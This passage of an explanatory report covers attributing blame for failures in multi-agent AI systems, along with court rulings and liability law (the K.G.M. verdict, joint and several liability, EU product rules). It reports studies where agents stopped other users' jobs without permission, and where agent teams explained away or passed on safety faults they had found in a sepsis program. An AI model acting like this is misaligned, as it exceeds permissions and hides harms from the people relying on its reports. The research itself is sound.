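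Training a model for the task can give much higher scores. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small model on 3,208 logs from the TracerTraj collection and tested it on 790 others. It identified the right agent 81% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time. Without further training, its accuracy on Who&When was 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps. TracerTraj's makers produced its labels automatically, partly by inserting faults into runs. This gives each log a known source of failure, but inserted faults may not resemble those that arise naturally.

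The table compares the main results. "Outputs" means that the investigator saw only what the agents produced.

| Test | Information or method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, long logs (Liao and colleagues) | Outputs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, short logs (Liao and colleagues) | Outputs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, long logs (Wang and colleagues) | Outputs and correct answer | Not reported | 24.1% |
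| Who&When, short logs (Wang and colleagues) | Outputs and correct answer | Not reported | 53.2% |
| TraceElephant (Chen and colleagues) | Outputs and correct answer | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant (Chen and colleagues) | Full record and correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant (Chen and colleagues) | The same, plus reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TracerTraj (Jiang and colleagues) | Model trained on similar logs | 81.0% | 63.3% |
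| Who&When, all logs (Jiang and colleagues) | The same model, no further training | 45.7% | 20.1% |

Many of these tests used models that are no longer the strongest. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Stronger models may well do better, though three newer models did worse than GPT-4o with the same method.

All these scores assume that one agent is at fault, but *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) allows for several. The method starts with a list of possible errors, such as an agent departing from the task's requirements. A language model first checks whether the whole log supports, contradicts or leaves open each hypothesis, then looks for the agents responsible. This order helps detect errors that no single agent's messages reveal, such as two agents working from inconsistent assumptions.

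Identifying both the faulty agent and the kind of error is much harder than identifying the agent alone. Qiao and colleagues use the F1 score, which falls if a method misses real faults or reports false ones, and reaches 100 only if it does neither. On a benchmark that allows several faulty agents per log, their best trained model scored 60 for agents but 12 for pairs of agent and error. Jiang and colleagues later raised those scores to 86 and 32.

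### When experts disagree

A method can match an expert's answer only as often as experts would match one another. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a serious limit. The researchers hired three specialists with at least five years' experience in AI to each examine 289 logs of failed runs independently. For every step, the specialists recorded whether it had helped cause the failure, why, and what the agent should have done. A long log took each specialist about half an hour.

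Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. Many of the disagreements were reasonable. One specialist might think the agents should have searched the web before writing any code, and so mark the first line of code as the mistake. Another might accept starting with code and mark a later step, where the code went wrong.

The specialists were more likely to disagree because they could mark as many steps as they liked and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on how a run ought to have gone. Chen and colleagues asked annotators for one step and gave them a rule for choosing it. Before any discussion, the annotators' agreement was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two results are not directly comparable, partly because the 16.2% leaves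 out all the steps that everyone considered harmless. But they suggest that a clear rule removes much of the disagreement by settling in advance a question on which the experts might reasonably differ, such as whether a missed check outweighs the original error.

If several answers are reasonable, a method that names a different step from the official one isn't necessarily wrong. In and colleagues therefore turned the specialists' marks into a ranking, with the steps that all three had marked at the top. They ran each language model three times per log and ranked its answers the same way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model's ranking scored 0.79 for agreement with the specialists' ranking on the short logs and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies gave slightly better results.

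The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at failure attribution than they are. That is probably right for short logs. On long logs, the models still differed considerably from the specialists even after the researchers allowed for several answers, so a flawed answer key doesn't fully explain the models' poor results.

### What a single culprit assumes

The search for one decisive error implicitly divides responsibility by assigning 100% of the failure to one agent and none to the rest. In the invented report on the town, the wrong figure got through only because both the researcher and the checker made errors. Each error is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value would give each agent half of the responsibility. A benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark either "the researcher" or "the checker" as wrong,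 depending on its rule.

This choice hardly matters to a developer, who can prevent the same failure by repairing either agent, but it matters a great deal if the researcher and checker belong to different companies and a client wants compensation. Choosing the earliest error would make the researcher's company pay all of it, while choosing the last missed chance to recover would make the checker's company pay. The second rule could discourage companies from offering checking agents, because they would become responsible for other companies' mistakes.

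When no single correction would have been enough to prevent a failure, Wang and colleagues define the decisive error as the step whose correction would have reduced the failure most. In one of their logs, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a program written in the language Unlambda. A web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions, the directing agent passed them on without checking them, and a third agent invented the answer "k", when the missing character was a backtick. Correcting either of the first two errors would have helped, but the researchers judged that correcting the invented answer would have helped most.

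Wang and colleagues score each step by how much closer the team would come to the right answer if that step were corrected once all the earlier steps had been. They add corrections only in the order in which the steps occurred, while the Shapley value averages over every order. If either of two errors alone would have ruined the answer, correcting the earlier one gains nothing, and then correcting the later one gains everything. The later agent therefore gets the whole score, although the Shapley value would divide it equally.

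The specialists' ranking doesn't show how to divide responsibility either. If two of three specialists marked a step, it has 67% agreement, but that figure measures how many specialists found fault with the step, not how much of the failure it caused. Wang and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic aid and warn against using it as an automated way to judge accountability.

### Failures that come from the team

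Some failures have no faulty message for an investigator to find. The review *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 logs in which poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained to behave safely could still act badly as a group.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, they asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 cases among 100 test patients, catching 95% would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between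 the two targets.

Either a single agent wrote the program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Because the researchers chose which runs used a team, the difference is the causal effect of using a team rather than a single agent.

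Their explanation is diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd fail to help. Agents in a team tended to keep to their own part of the program. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to find that it missed sick patients. Those that found the problem were less likely to fix it, and sometimes explained it away or left it to another agent.

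Across the five models, the single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't randomly assign the agents' behavior. A language model also judged that behavior from the logs and was given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments even though it was told to quote evidence for each one.

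The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help in the sepsis task either. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the more capable models. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with written safety requirements from the manager.

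The statement seems to have worked differently from the lead. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm, but it made their decisions more cautious. So diffusion of responsibility was not the only difference between safe and unsafe teams.

A second task, a news recommender, gave weaker support. The agents had to choose between attracting views and keeping out misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 12 to 17 points for four models and by 3 points for Mythos Preview, which had shown the largest gap in the sepsis task. A safety lead and written requirements again helped most. But testing, discovery and repair consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were Anthropic's, so agents from other developers may behave differently.

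Failure attribution handles such cases badly. Any of the nine agents could have run the finished program, and if one had tested it and fixed the fault, the harm might have been avoided. Each agent's omission is then a but-for cause, like the failure of every doctor in a hospital to treat one patient. The success of the safety lead suggests that it is more useful to examine the decision about who does what. No agent had the job of testing the whole program until the researchers created that job. In a company, the person who designed the team would create it.

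Identical agents can also fail together without neglecting anything. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents running on the same model chose where to send jobs. In one condition, every group saw the same record of an earlier success, and in all 24 groups every agent chose the same option. The agents' tendency to respond alike to the same information accounted for the average loss of output. Each choice may look reasonable in its own log, but the loss came from how the choices combined, and the people who filled the group with copies of one model contributed to it.

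### Separate agents for separate people

Paliskara and colleagues studied a situation closer to the problem of several companies, because each agent in their teams serves a different person. They compared these teams to a single agent, called a coordinator, that serves everyone, using 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. No agent was hostile, but the users' requests competed for something limited.

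In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. Separate Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a coordinator achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size, which suggests that no agent had taken responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

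Agents from some other developers had a different fault. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Yet runs with such interference usually produced more value overall than runs of the same scenario without it. An investigator therefore has to specify the harm before assigning fault, because these agents may have reduced the group's lost output while harming the users whose jobs they stopped.

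Unread messages were a major problem when personal assistants arranged a shared order or booking. One person in each group had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request. But the request was in the text the agent was working from in only 47% to 67% of cases, because agents often checked out first. Groups honored the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in that text, and 19% to 36% of the time when it wasn't.

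The researchers tested whether the platform's design contributed to the failures, in addition to the more obvious cause, an agent ordering too soon. They reran failed attempts with a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 succeeded in 73.1% of reruns, compared with 45.5% in plain reruns, and Sonnet 5 succeeded in 62.3%, compared with 30.3%. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. The platform's design was therefore part of the cause, although an investigator would find no messages from the platform in the log.

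Poor group results can come from the habits of individual agents rather than from coordination, and such habits explained much of the apparent group failure in one simulated clinic. Separate agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. Opus 5 teams succeeded for 81% of patients when their agents could not message one another, and for 69.5% in comparable runs when they could. Many agents preferred to book a later day or offer some other help. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish before ending the call raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%.

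### Rival agents and outside victims

Most tests of failure attribution use teams whose agents share a goal and answer to one operator. The tests also cover few systems. Who&When and the specialists' 289 logs both come from Magentic-One and Captain-Agent working on similar tasks, and TraceElephant adds only one more system. The usual failure is a wrong answer or a program that doesn't work, which harms nobody outside the team.

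The definition of a decisive error depends on that shared goal. When a purchasing agent overpays a seller's agent, a correction that saved the buyer money would reduce the seller's gain, so there is no single successful result for it to restore. A team can also complete its task successfully while harming someone else. If agents write a persuasive advertisement that includes a false claim about a competitor, a search for the step where the task failed will find nothing. The investigator would have to specify the harm first, and then ask which steps made a difference to it.

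Evidence would also be harder to obtain, because rival companies have reasons to keep their agents' instructions private, whereas a single operator can record everything its agents receive. An investigator might have only the messages that passed between the companies' agents. This is similar to the outputs-only condition in TraceElephant, where the automated investigator named the right step 17% of the time, even though it had every agent's outputs and the correct answer to the task.

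## How courts and liability law divide responsibility

A court can order companies to hand over records that outside investigators rarely obtain, and it has to decide a case even when the evidence about causes is incomplete. If several companies contributed to the harm, it also needs a rule for dividing the damages among them. In a recent lawsuit over social media addiction, a jury divided the damages between two platforms.

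### The K.G.M. trial

The plaintiff, called K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley at trial, was 20 when her case reached a jury. She testified that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and was on social media "all day long" as a child, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. She blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). She said these features made her use the platforms compulsively, and that this led to anxiety, depression, a distorted view of her body and suicidal thoughts.

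Before the trial, Meta, Google and TikTok's owner ByteDance asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to rule in their favor without a jury. They relied partly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to other people's posts, so any harm came from the posts. Kuhl rejected this argument in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). She reasoned that a feature that drives someone to keep watching harmful material can itself be a cause of the harm, and that a platform is not immune just because the claim would not exist without that material. Both the feature and the posts could be but-for causes of the same injury.

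Judge Kuhl thought the evidence was sufficient for a jury. K.G.M. had testified that autoplay on YouTube and infinite scroll on Instagram harmed her, and an expert witness, Bagot, had concluded that such features could cause the kind of mental harm K.G.M. described. Kuhl allowed Bagot's evidence about features that several platforms shared to count against each of them, including TikTok. Even if that evidence shows that endless scrolling can harm a child, it does not show how much of one child's harm came from each app that used it.

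TikTok and Snap settled just before jury selection, so only Meta and YouTube went to trial. An article from AEI, a Washington research institute, quotes an instruction that jurors could not hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. They could consider only harm from the design or operation of the platforms. The verdict therefore does not show that a recommender chose harmful items, which is the claim at issue in the dispute over YouTube and extremism.

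The central causal question on Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta was "Was Meta's negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?" The form included the same question about Meta's failure to warn users. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional sentence brings the test close to the but-for test by excluding conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges are supposed to omit that sentence when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm (overdetermination).

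K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, explained the idea of a substantial factor by telling jurors that a cupcake contains very little baking soda, but the baking soda is a substantial factor in making it rise. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial*, also report that Meta framed the question as whether K.G.M.'s struggles would have existed without Instagram. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. This was a strong reply to the claim that Instagram started her problems, but a weaker one to her actual claim that addiction to social media had made them worse, because a difficult home can make a child more vulnerable to an app and both can contribute.

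YouTube's lawyers argued mostly about how much the plaintiff had used the platform. According to Fortune (2026), they told the jury that she had watched an average of 29 minutes a day over five years, that she had spent about a minute a day on Shorts, the part of YouTube with infinite scroll, and that she had used YouTube less as she grew older. They also compared YouTube to television and denied that it was social media. An average can hide months of heavy use in childhood, but these figures were evidence about one platform's contribution, unlike much of the expert evidence.

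### What the 70 and 30 percent measure

On March 25, 2026, the jury found both companies negligent and awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensatory damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, and split them the same way. Meta's total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that jurors voted 10 to 2 on negligence and harm and 9 to 3 on damages and the split. Nine votes were the minimum, so one more dissenter would have blocked the split.

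On the *Verdict Form* for damages, jurors had to assign each company a percentage of "responsibility for K.G.M.'s harm", with the percentages totaling 100%. They did not have to explain how they arrived at 70 and 30. The foreman told reporters that no single piece of evidence had been decisive, according to Fox News (2026). Another juror mentioned Mark Zuckerberg's testimony, which she said he had changed a couple of times.

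YouTube's usage figures may have persuaded some jurors that it had contributed less. Zuckerberg's performance as a witness could matter to a judgment about fault, but it has nothing to do with how much Instagram affected a child. Jurors could combine fault and contribution under the word "responsibility", so the 70% is not an estimate of how much of her illness Instagram caused.

The percentages also cover only the companies that were still in court. The jury's form had no line for TikTok, Snap or K.G.M.'s family, although she had originally blamed all four platforms and both sides agreed that her home life was troubled. If, for example, the jury had assigned a combined 30% to TikTok and Snap and kept the same ratio between Meta and YouTube, Meta's share would have been 49% and YouTube's 21%. California law lets juries assign fault to parties that have settled if a defendant proves that fault,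 so the form could have included more than two companies.

Kuhl told the jurors to decide the case against each company "as if it were a separate lawsuit". This protects a company from paying for a codefendant's bad behavior, but it also means that nobody asked the jurors about interaction effects. If notifications from one app drew K.G.M. back to her phone and she then spent an hour on the other, the two companies' designs produced that hour together. The jurors might have counted it against either company, or both, when they assigned percentages of responsibility that had to add up to 100.

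### One verdict and many settlements

Both companies asked for a new trial, and Kuhl refused on June 9. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she again rejected their Section 230 argument. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s side, says she also declined to overturn the verdict, finding enough evidence that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor. A judge reviewing a verdict this way decides whether reasonable jurors could have reached it, without recalculating the percentages.

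Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Meta repeated its view that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The verdict linked one teenager's mental health to two apps, which is compatible with Meta's causal claim.

K.G.M.'s case was a "bellwether", a test case meant to guide the settlement of thousands of others. The next bellwether trial was due to start in the summer, but Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled, and the plaintiff, R.K.C., then dropped her claims against Meta. The case after that combined the claims of two plaintiffs, K.D.B. and S.J. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before trial. Jury selection for the trial of Meta and Snap began on October 28, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

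That trial never reached opening statements. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports that Meta, which had already settled with S.J., settled with K.D.B. on October 30, during jury selection. Snap was then the only defendant, and it settled on November 2. Opening statements were due two days later, according to Kitson (2026), in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*. All the terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the four companies paid in roughly the proportions a jury would have chosen.

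It is also hard to tell from the settlements who would have won at trial. In Bansal (2026), *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson says the companies have decent defenses on causation, since it is hard to show that one feature harmed one person, but settle even cases they might win because a jury could award a massive sum. Another law professor, Eric Goldman, says that bellwethers should show how often plaintiffs would win and what each case is worth, and that settled cases show neither. The settlements also leave K.G.M.'s 70 and 30 as the only jury division in this group of California cases. It is a poor guide to the other cases because it is a single decision by nine jurors and covers only two of the four companies.

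### An inquest and a mass shooting

An inquest can find that several platforms contributed to a death without dividing responsibility between them. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In the six months before her death, she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, about 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest had emailed her suggestions for more images about depression. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that this content contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

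That phrase sets a low threshold. A contribution counts if it probably made more than a trivial difference, and it counts no less because another platform also contributed. Walker could therefore consider material from Instagram and Pinterest together. English law also forbids a coroner to word the conclusion so that it appears to decide anyone's civil liability. No company's payment depended on his answer, so he had no reason to produce percentages. He sent his report on preventing future deaths to several platforms and the government. His finding was probably as exact as the evidence allowed, but a civil court could not have determined from it what Pinterest owed.

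In May 2022, a white gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' families sued companies behind platforms including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat, Reddit, Discord, 4chan and Twitch. Some also sued the gunman's parents and companies that had supplied his equipment. The platforms' alleged roles differed. A report by New York's attorney general found that the gunman was radicalized on 4chan, kept a diary of his plans on Discord and broadcast the attack on Twitch. The plaintiffs also argued that addictive recommender systems had fed him racist material.

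A trial judge allowed the suits to continue in March 2024. In July 2025 a state appeals court reversed, 3 to 2, and dismissed the claims against the social media companies. The split vote gave the plaintiffs a right to appeal to New York's highest court. The majority reasoned that white supremacist content had allegedly made him violent, rather than a general habit of using social media, and that Section 230 and the First Amendment protected the companies from liability for that content. The dissenting judges would have treated the recommenders as the companies' own conduct.

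Kuhl and the Buffalo majority differed partly over how the law should treat harm caused by design and content together. In both cases the plaintiffs said that a design had kept a young person watching and that what he or she watched did damage. Removing either the design or the content might have prevented the harm. Kuhl thought the design's role could support a claim even though the content also played a role, whereas the Buffalo majority thought the content's role defeated the claim. No measurement could settle this, because the judges disagreed about the legal effect of a joint cause, not its size. The facts also differ. K.G.M. could say that hours of scrolling harmed her whatever was on the screen. The Buffalo shooting could not plausibly be blamed on scrolling regardless of content, and the gunman also chose to commit murder.

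### Who pays for a missing or unknown share

When a court finds several companies liable, one of them may be bankrupt, absent or impossible to identify. The main liability rules differ in who bears that company's share of the loss.

In a hypothetical case, a court sets a woman's damages at $1 million and assigns 50% of the responsibility to a video site, 30% to a social feed and 20% to a search engine. The feed's owner is bankrupt and pays nothing.

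Under joint and several liability, the woman can collect the whole $1 million from the video site. The site can then demand contributions from the others. Because it will get nothing from the feed, many courts would divide the missing $300,000 between the two solvent companies in proportion to their shares, 5 to 2. The video site would then pay about $714,000 and the search engine $286,000. Without that adjustment, the video site would cover the whole $300,000 and pay $800,000.

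Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own percentage of the damages. The woman collects $500,000 and $200,000, and she bears the other $300,000 herself.

Market share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumor. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The court held that if she sued companies representing a substantial share of the market, each would owe a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the pills. In 1988 the court ruled that a company owes only its own share, so the victim is not compensated for the shares of companies that are bankrupt or not in court.

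In the invented case, suppose the court cannot determine the 50, 30 and 20 percent and instead uses each company's share of the time people spend online. The video site has 40% of that time, the feed 25%, the search engine 15%, and companies she has not sued have the other 20%.

| Rule | Video site pays | Search engine pays | Feed's owner pays | Woman receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, gap shared 5 to 2 | $714,000 | $286,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
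| Several only | $500,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $700,000 |
| Market share | $400,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $550,000 |

Many American states mix these rules. Since 1986, California has applied joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, and several-only liability to pain and suffering. If $400,000 of the woman's damages were for economic losses, she could collect all of that plus 70% of the remaining $600,000, for a total of $820,000.

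The table assumes that each company's share of responsibility is known. If it isn't, joint liability still lets the victim collect in full, because she doesn't need to know the shares. The companies bear the uncertainty and have to argue about the shares among themselves. Several-only liability requires a share for every company before anyone pays. If a jury has too little evidence, it must guess, and a plaintiff who has to prove each company's share bears much of the risk that the guess is too low.

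Under market share liability, a company that made 30% of the pills pays 30% of each victim's damages. Across many cases, its total payments should roughly match the harm it caused, even though it pays some women it never harmed. That reasoning depends on the pills being identical, and American courts have mostly been reluctant to extend the rule beyond interchangeable products. Social feeds are not interchangeable, since a small site devoted to self-harm could do more damage in an hour than a music app does in a month. The rule was also meant for victims like Sindell, who knew how she had been harmed but not by which company. The woman on the path to extremism knows which companies' systems she used but not what each of them did to her.

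Some British workers inhaled asbestos dust at several employers' premises and later developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, but doctors could not tell whose dust had caused it. In *Fairchild* (2002) the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed them to claim against any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006) it decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Many of the employers no longer existed, so victims and their families would have had to bear those employers' shares of the loss. Parliament restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma less than three months later. It had no new evidence about causes and was deciding who should bear the loss when the cause could not be proved.

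### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has chosen joint liability for defective products, including software and AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

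Suppose a household buys an AI agent that manages its energy use. The agent runs on another company's language model and controls a heater made by a third. One night the agent misreads a price signal and switches the heater on and off hundreds of times. The heater's software doesn't limit switching, and the heater catches fire. Each company says its product would have been safe if the other products had been better designed.

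Under the directive, a court deciding whether the heater was defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to connect to it, so the heater's maker can't assume that agents will behave well. The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. If a defect in the language model made the agent defective, the model's supplier can be liable as the maker of a component, alongside the agent's maker. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. If a third party's act also contributed to the damage, that does not reduce a company's liability to the injured person.

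The household might still find it hard to prove what happened inside three companies' software. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if a company fails to comply. If the household proves a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage when the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the household need only show that a defect, a causal link, or both are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

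The presumption about typical damage will probably be the least helpful one for harms from interaction. A missing temperature limit typically causes fires, but this particular combination of agent and heater may be new. The presumption for complex cases fits better, though national courts will have to decide what degree of likelihood is enough. None of the presumptions determines each company's share of the harm. The household doesn't need those shares settled, and the companies must work them out later under national rules on contribution.

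The directive also leaves out many of the cases that AI agents seem likely to produce. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used solely for professional purposes. A company whose purchasing agent overspends by $10,000 cannot recover the money under the directive, both because it is a company and because the loss is purely financial. According to the directive's introduction, information is not a product, so a person harmed by extremist videos would have to blame the software that arranged them. That raises again the question on which the Buffalo judges disagreed. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Makers of agents might well argue this about a failure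 that appears only when many different agents interact.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The directive would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had influenced what an AI system did, but the claimant would still have had to show that the system's output caused the damage. The presumption would have helped claimants connect a company's fault to its feed's output, but not connect the feed to its effect on a reader, which researchers have struggled to measure with bots, browsing records and experiments. The withdrawal leaves fault claims to the ordinary law of each member state.

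### Who answers for an AI agent in American law

Courts in North America have shown little interest in treating software as a separate party. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay. Responsibility was easy to assign because one company ran the chatbot and dealt with the customer.

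Two American cases have tested whether the company that supplies the software can be liable as well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant says that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge let him sue Workday on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it, making it their legal agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge let her sue Google too, as the alleged supplier of a component. Both were early rulings on whether a claim could proceed, and neither divided responsibility.

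A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system acted autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault. The law therefore removes a defense when only one company and its agent are involved, but in a dispute between several companies, each can still argue that another company's agent caused the harm, which may be true.

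Proposals in Congress differ on whether developers or users of AI systems should bear more of the risk. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, leaving those professionals with more of the risk. To qualify, developers would have to publish certain information about their systems. Neither bill clearly identifies one party as liable when the fault lies in the connection between two systems.

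By autumn 2026 the social media cases had become part of this argument, because an AI agent's interface and behavior are also design choices. Crowell & Moring had advised gaming, streaming and messaging companies to take note of K.G.M. as well. Critics want to limit the case's reach. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* argues that plaintiffs should have to prove that a flawed design directly caused the harm and that any reasonable person could have foreseen it. The institute, which favors limited government, warns that platforms would otherwise recommend less and remove lawful speech. The proposed test is defensible for harms with one main cause, but when several systems interact, requiring direct causation could let every company escape liability, since each one's effect on the victim passes partly through the others.

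### The case for strict and joint liability, and against it

Strict liability spares the victim from proving carelessness, which may be impossible when the failure occurred between two companies' agents and each agent followed reasonable instructions. It also affects how much a company does, not just how carefully it acts. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that under a negligence rule, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents it still causes, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how far to expand. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for them, so it might deploy fewer agents or keep them away from tasks where mistakes are costly.

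Joint liability also has the practical advantage of putting the risk on the companies that connect their agents. They can buy insurance, agree in advance on who will pay, and refuse to deal with partners who could not cover a loss. The injured person usually cannot do any of this and may not know that the partners exist.

The main objection is that a company may have to pay for harm it did little to cause. A search engine with a 20% share would owe the full $1 million if the other two companies were bankrupt. Plaintiffs would have a reason to add a rich company to every suit, and rich companies would have a reason not to connect with small ones. The rule could also discourage companies from offering agents that check other agents' work.

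Presumptions of causation have a similar drawback. Suppose that a platform's design caused 18 of every 100 cases of some illness among its users, and nobody can tell which 18. Under the ordinary rule, each claimant has to show that the design more likely than not caused their illness. The chance that it did is only 18%, so all 100 claims fail and the platform pays nothing. If courts instead presume causation and the platform cannot rebut it, all 100 claims succeed and the platform pays for more than five times the harm it did. Making it pay 18% of every claim makes the total correct, but the 18 people it harmed recover less than a fifth of their losses.

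Neither joint nor several liability gives every company the right incentive. In the earlier example, a search engine, a recommender and a feed together led 140 more people to view harmful content. Shutting down the recommender would have prevented 110 of those cases, but its Shapley value was 60. Suppose each case costs society $1,000. Under several liability, if the recommender's owner pays only its Shapley share, shutting down saves it $60,000. It would therefore keep the recommender running if shutting down lost it $80,000 in profit, even though shutting down would prevent $110,000 of harm. Under joint liability, if the owner had to pay for all 140 cases and could recover nothing from the other companies, it would give up as much as $140,000 in profit to prevent the same $110,000 of harm.

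Charging every company for the harm it could have prevented would correct both errors, but the three bills would total $270,000 for $140,000 of harm. A regulator could collect that much in fines, but a court compensating victims normally cannot, so it has to accept some distortion. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a related result in 1982 for teams that divide exactly what they produce among their members. The distortion matters less where courts can judge each company's care fairly well, because a negligent company then pays for its failure to take a particular precaution.

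Joint liability seems more defensible when companies chose to work together, as the makers of the heater and the energy agent may have done, than when their systems merely reached the same person. Partners can negotiate over risk beforehand. The four companies whose systems the woman used on her path to extremism had no contract with one another and could not have known which competitor she would use next, so joint liability would work more like compulsory insurance for one another's users.

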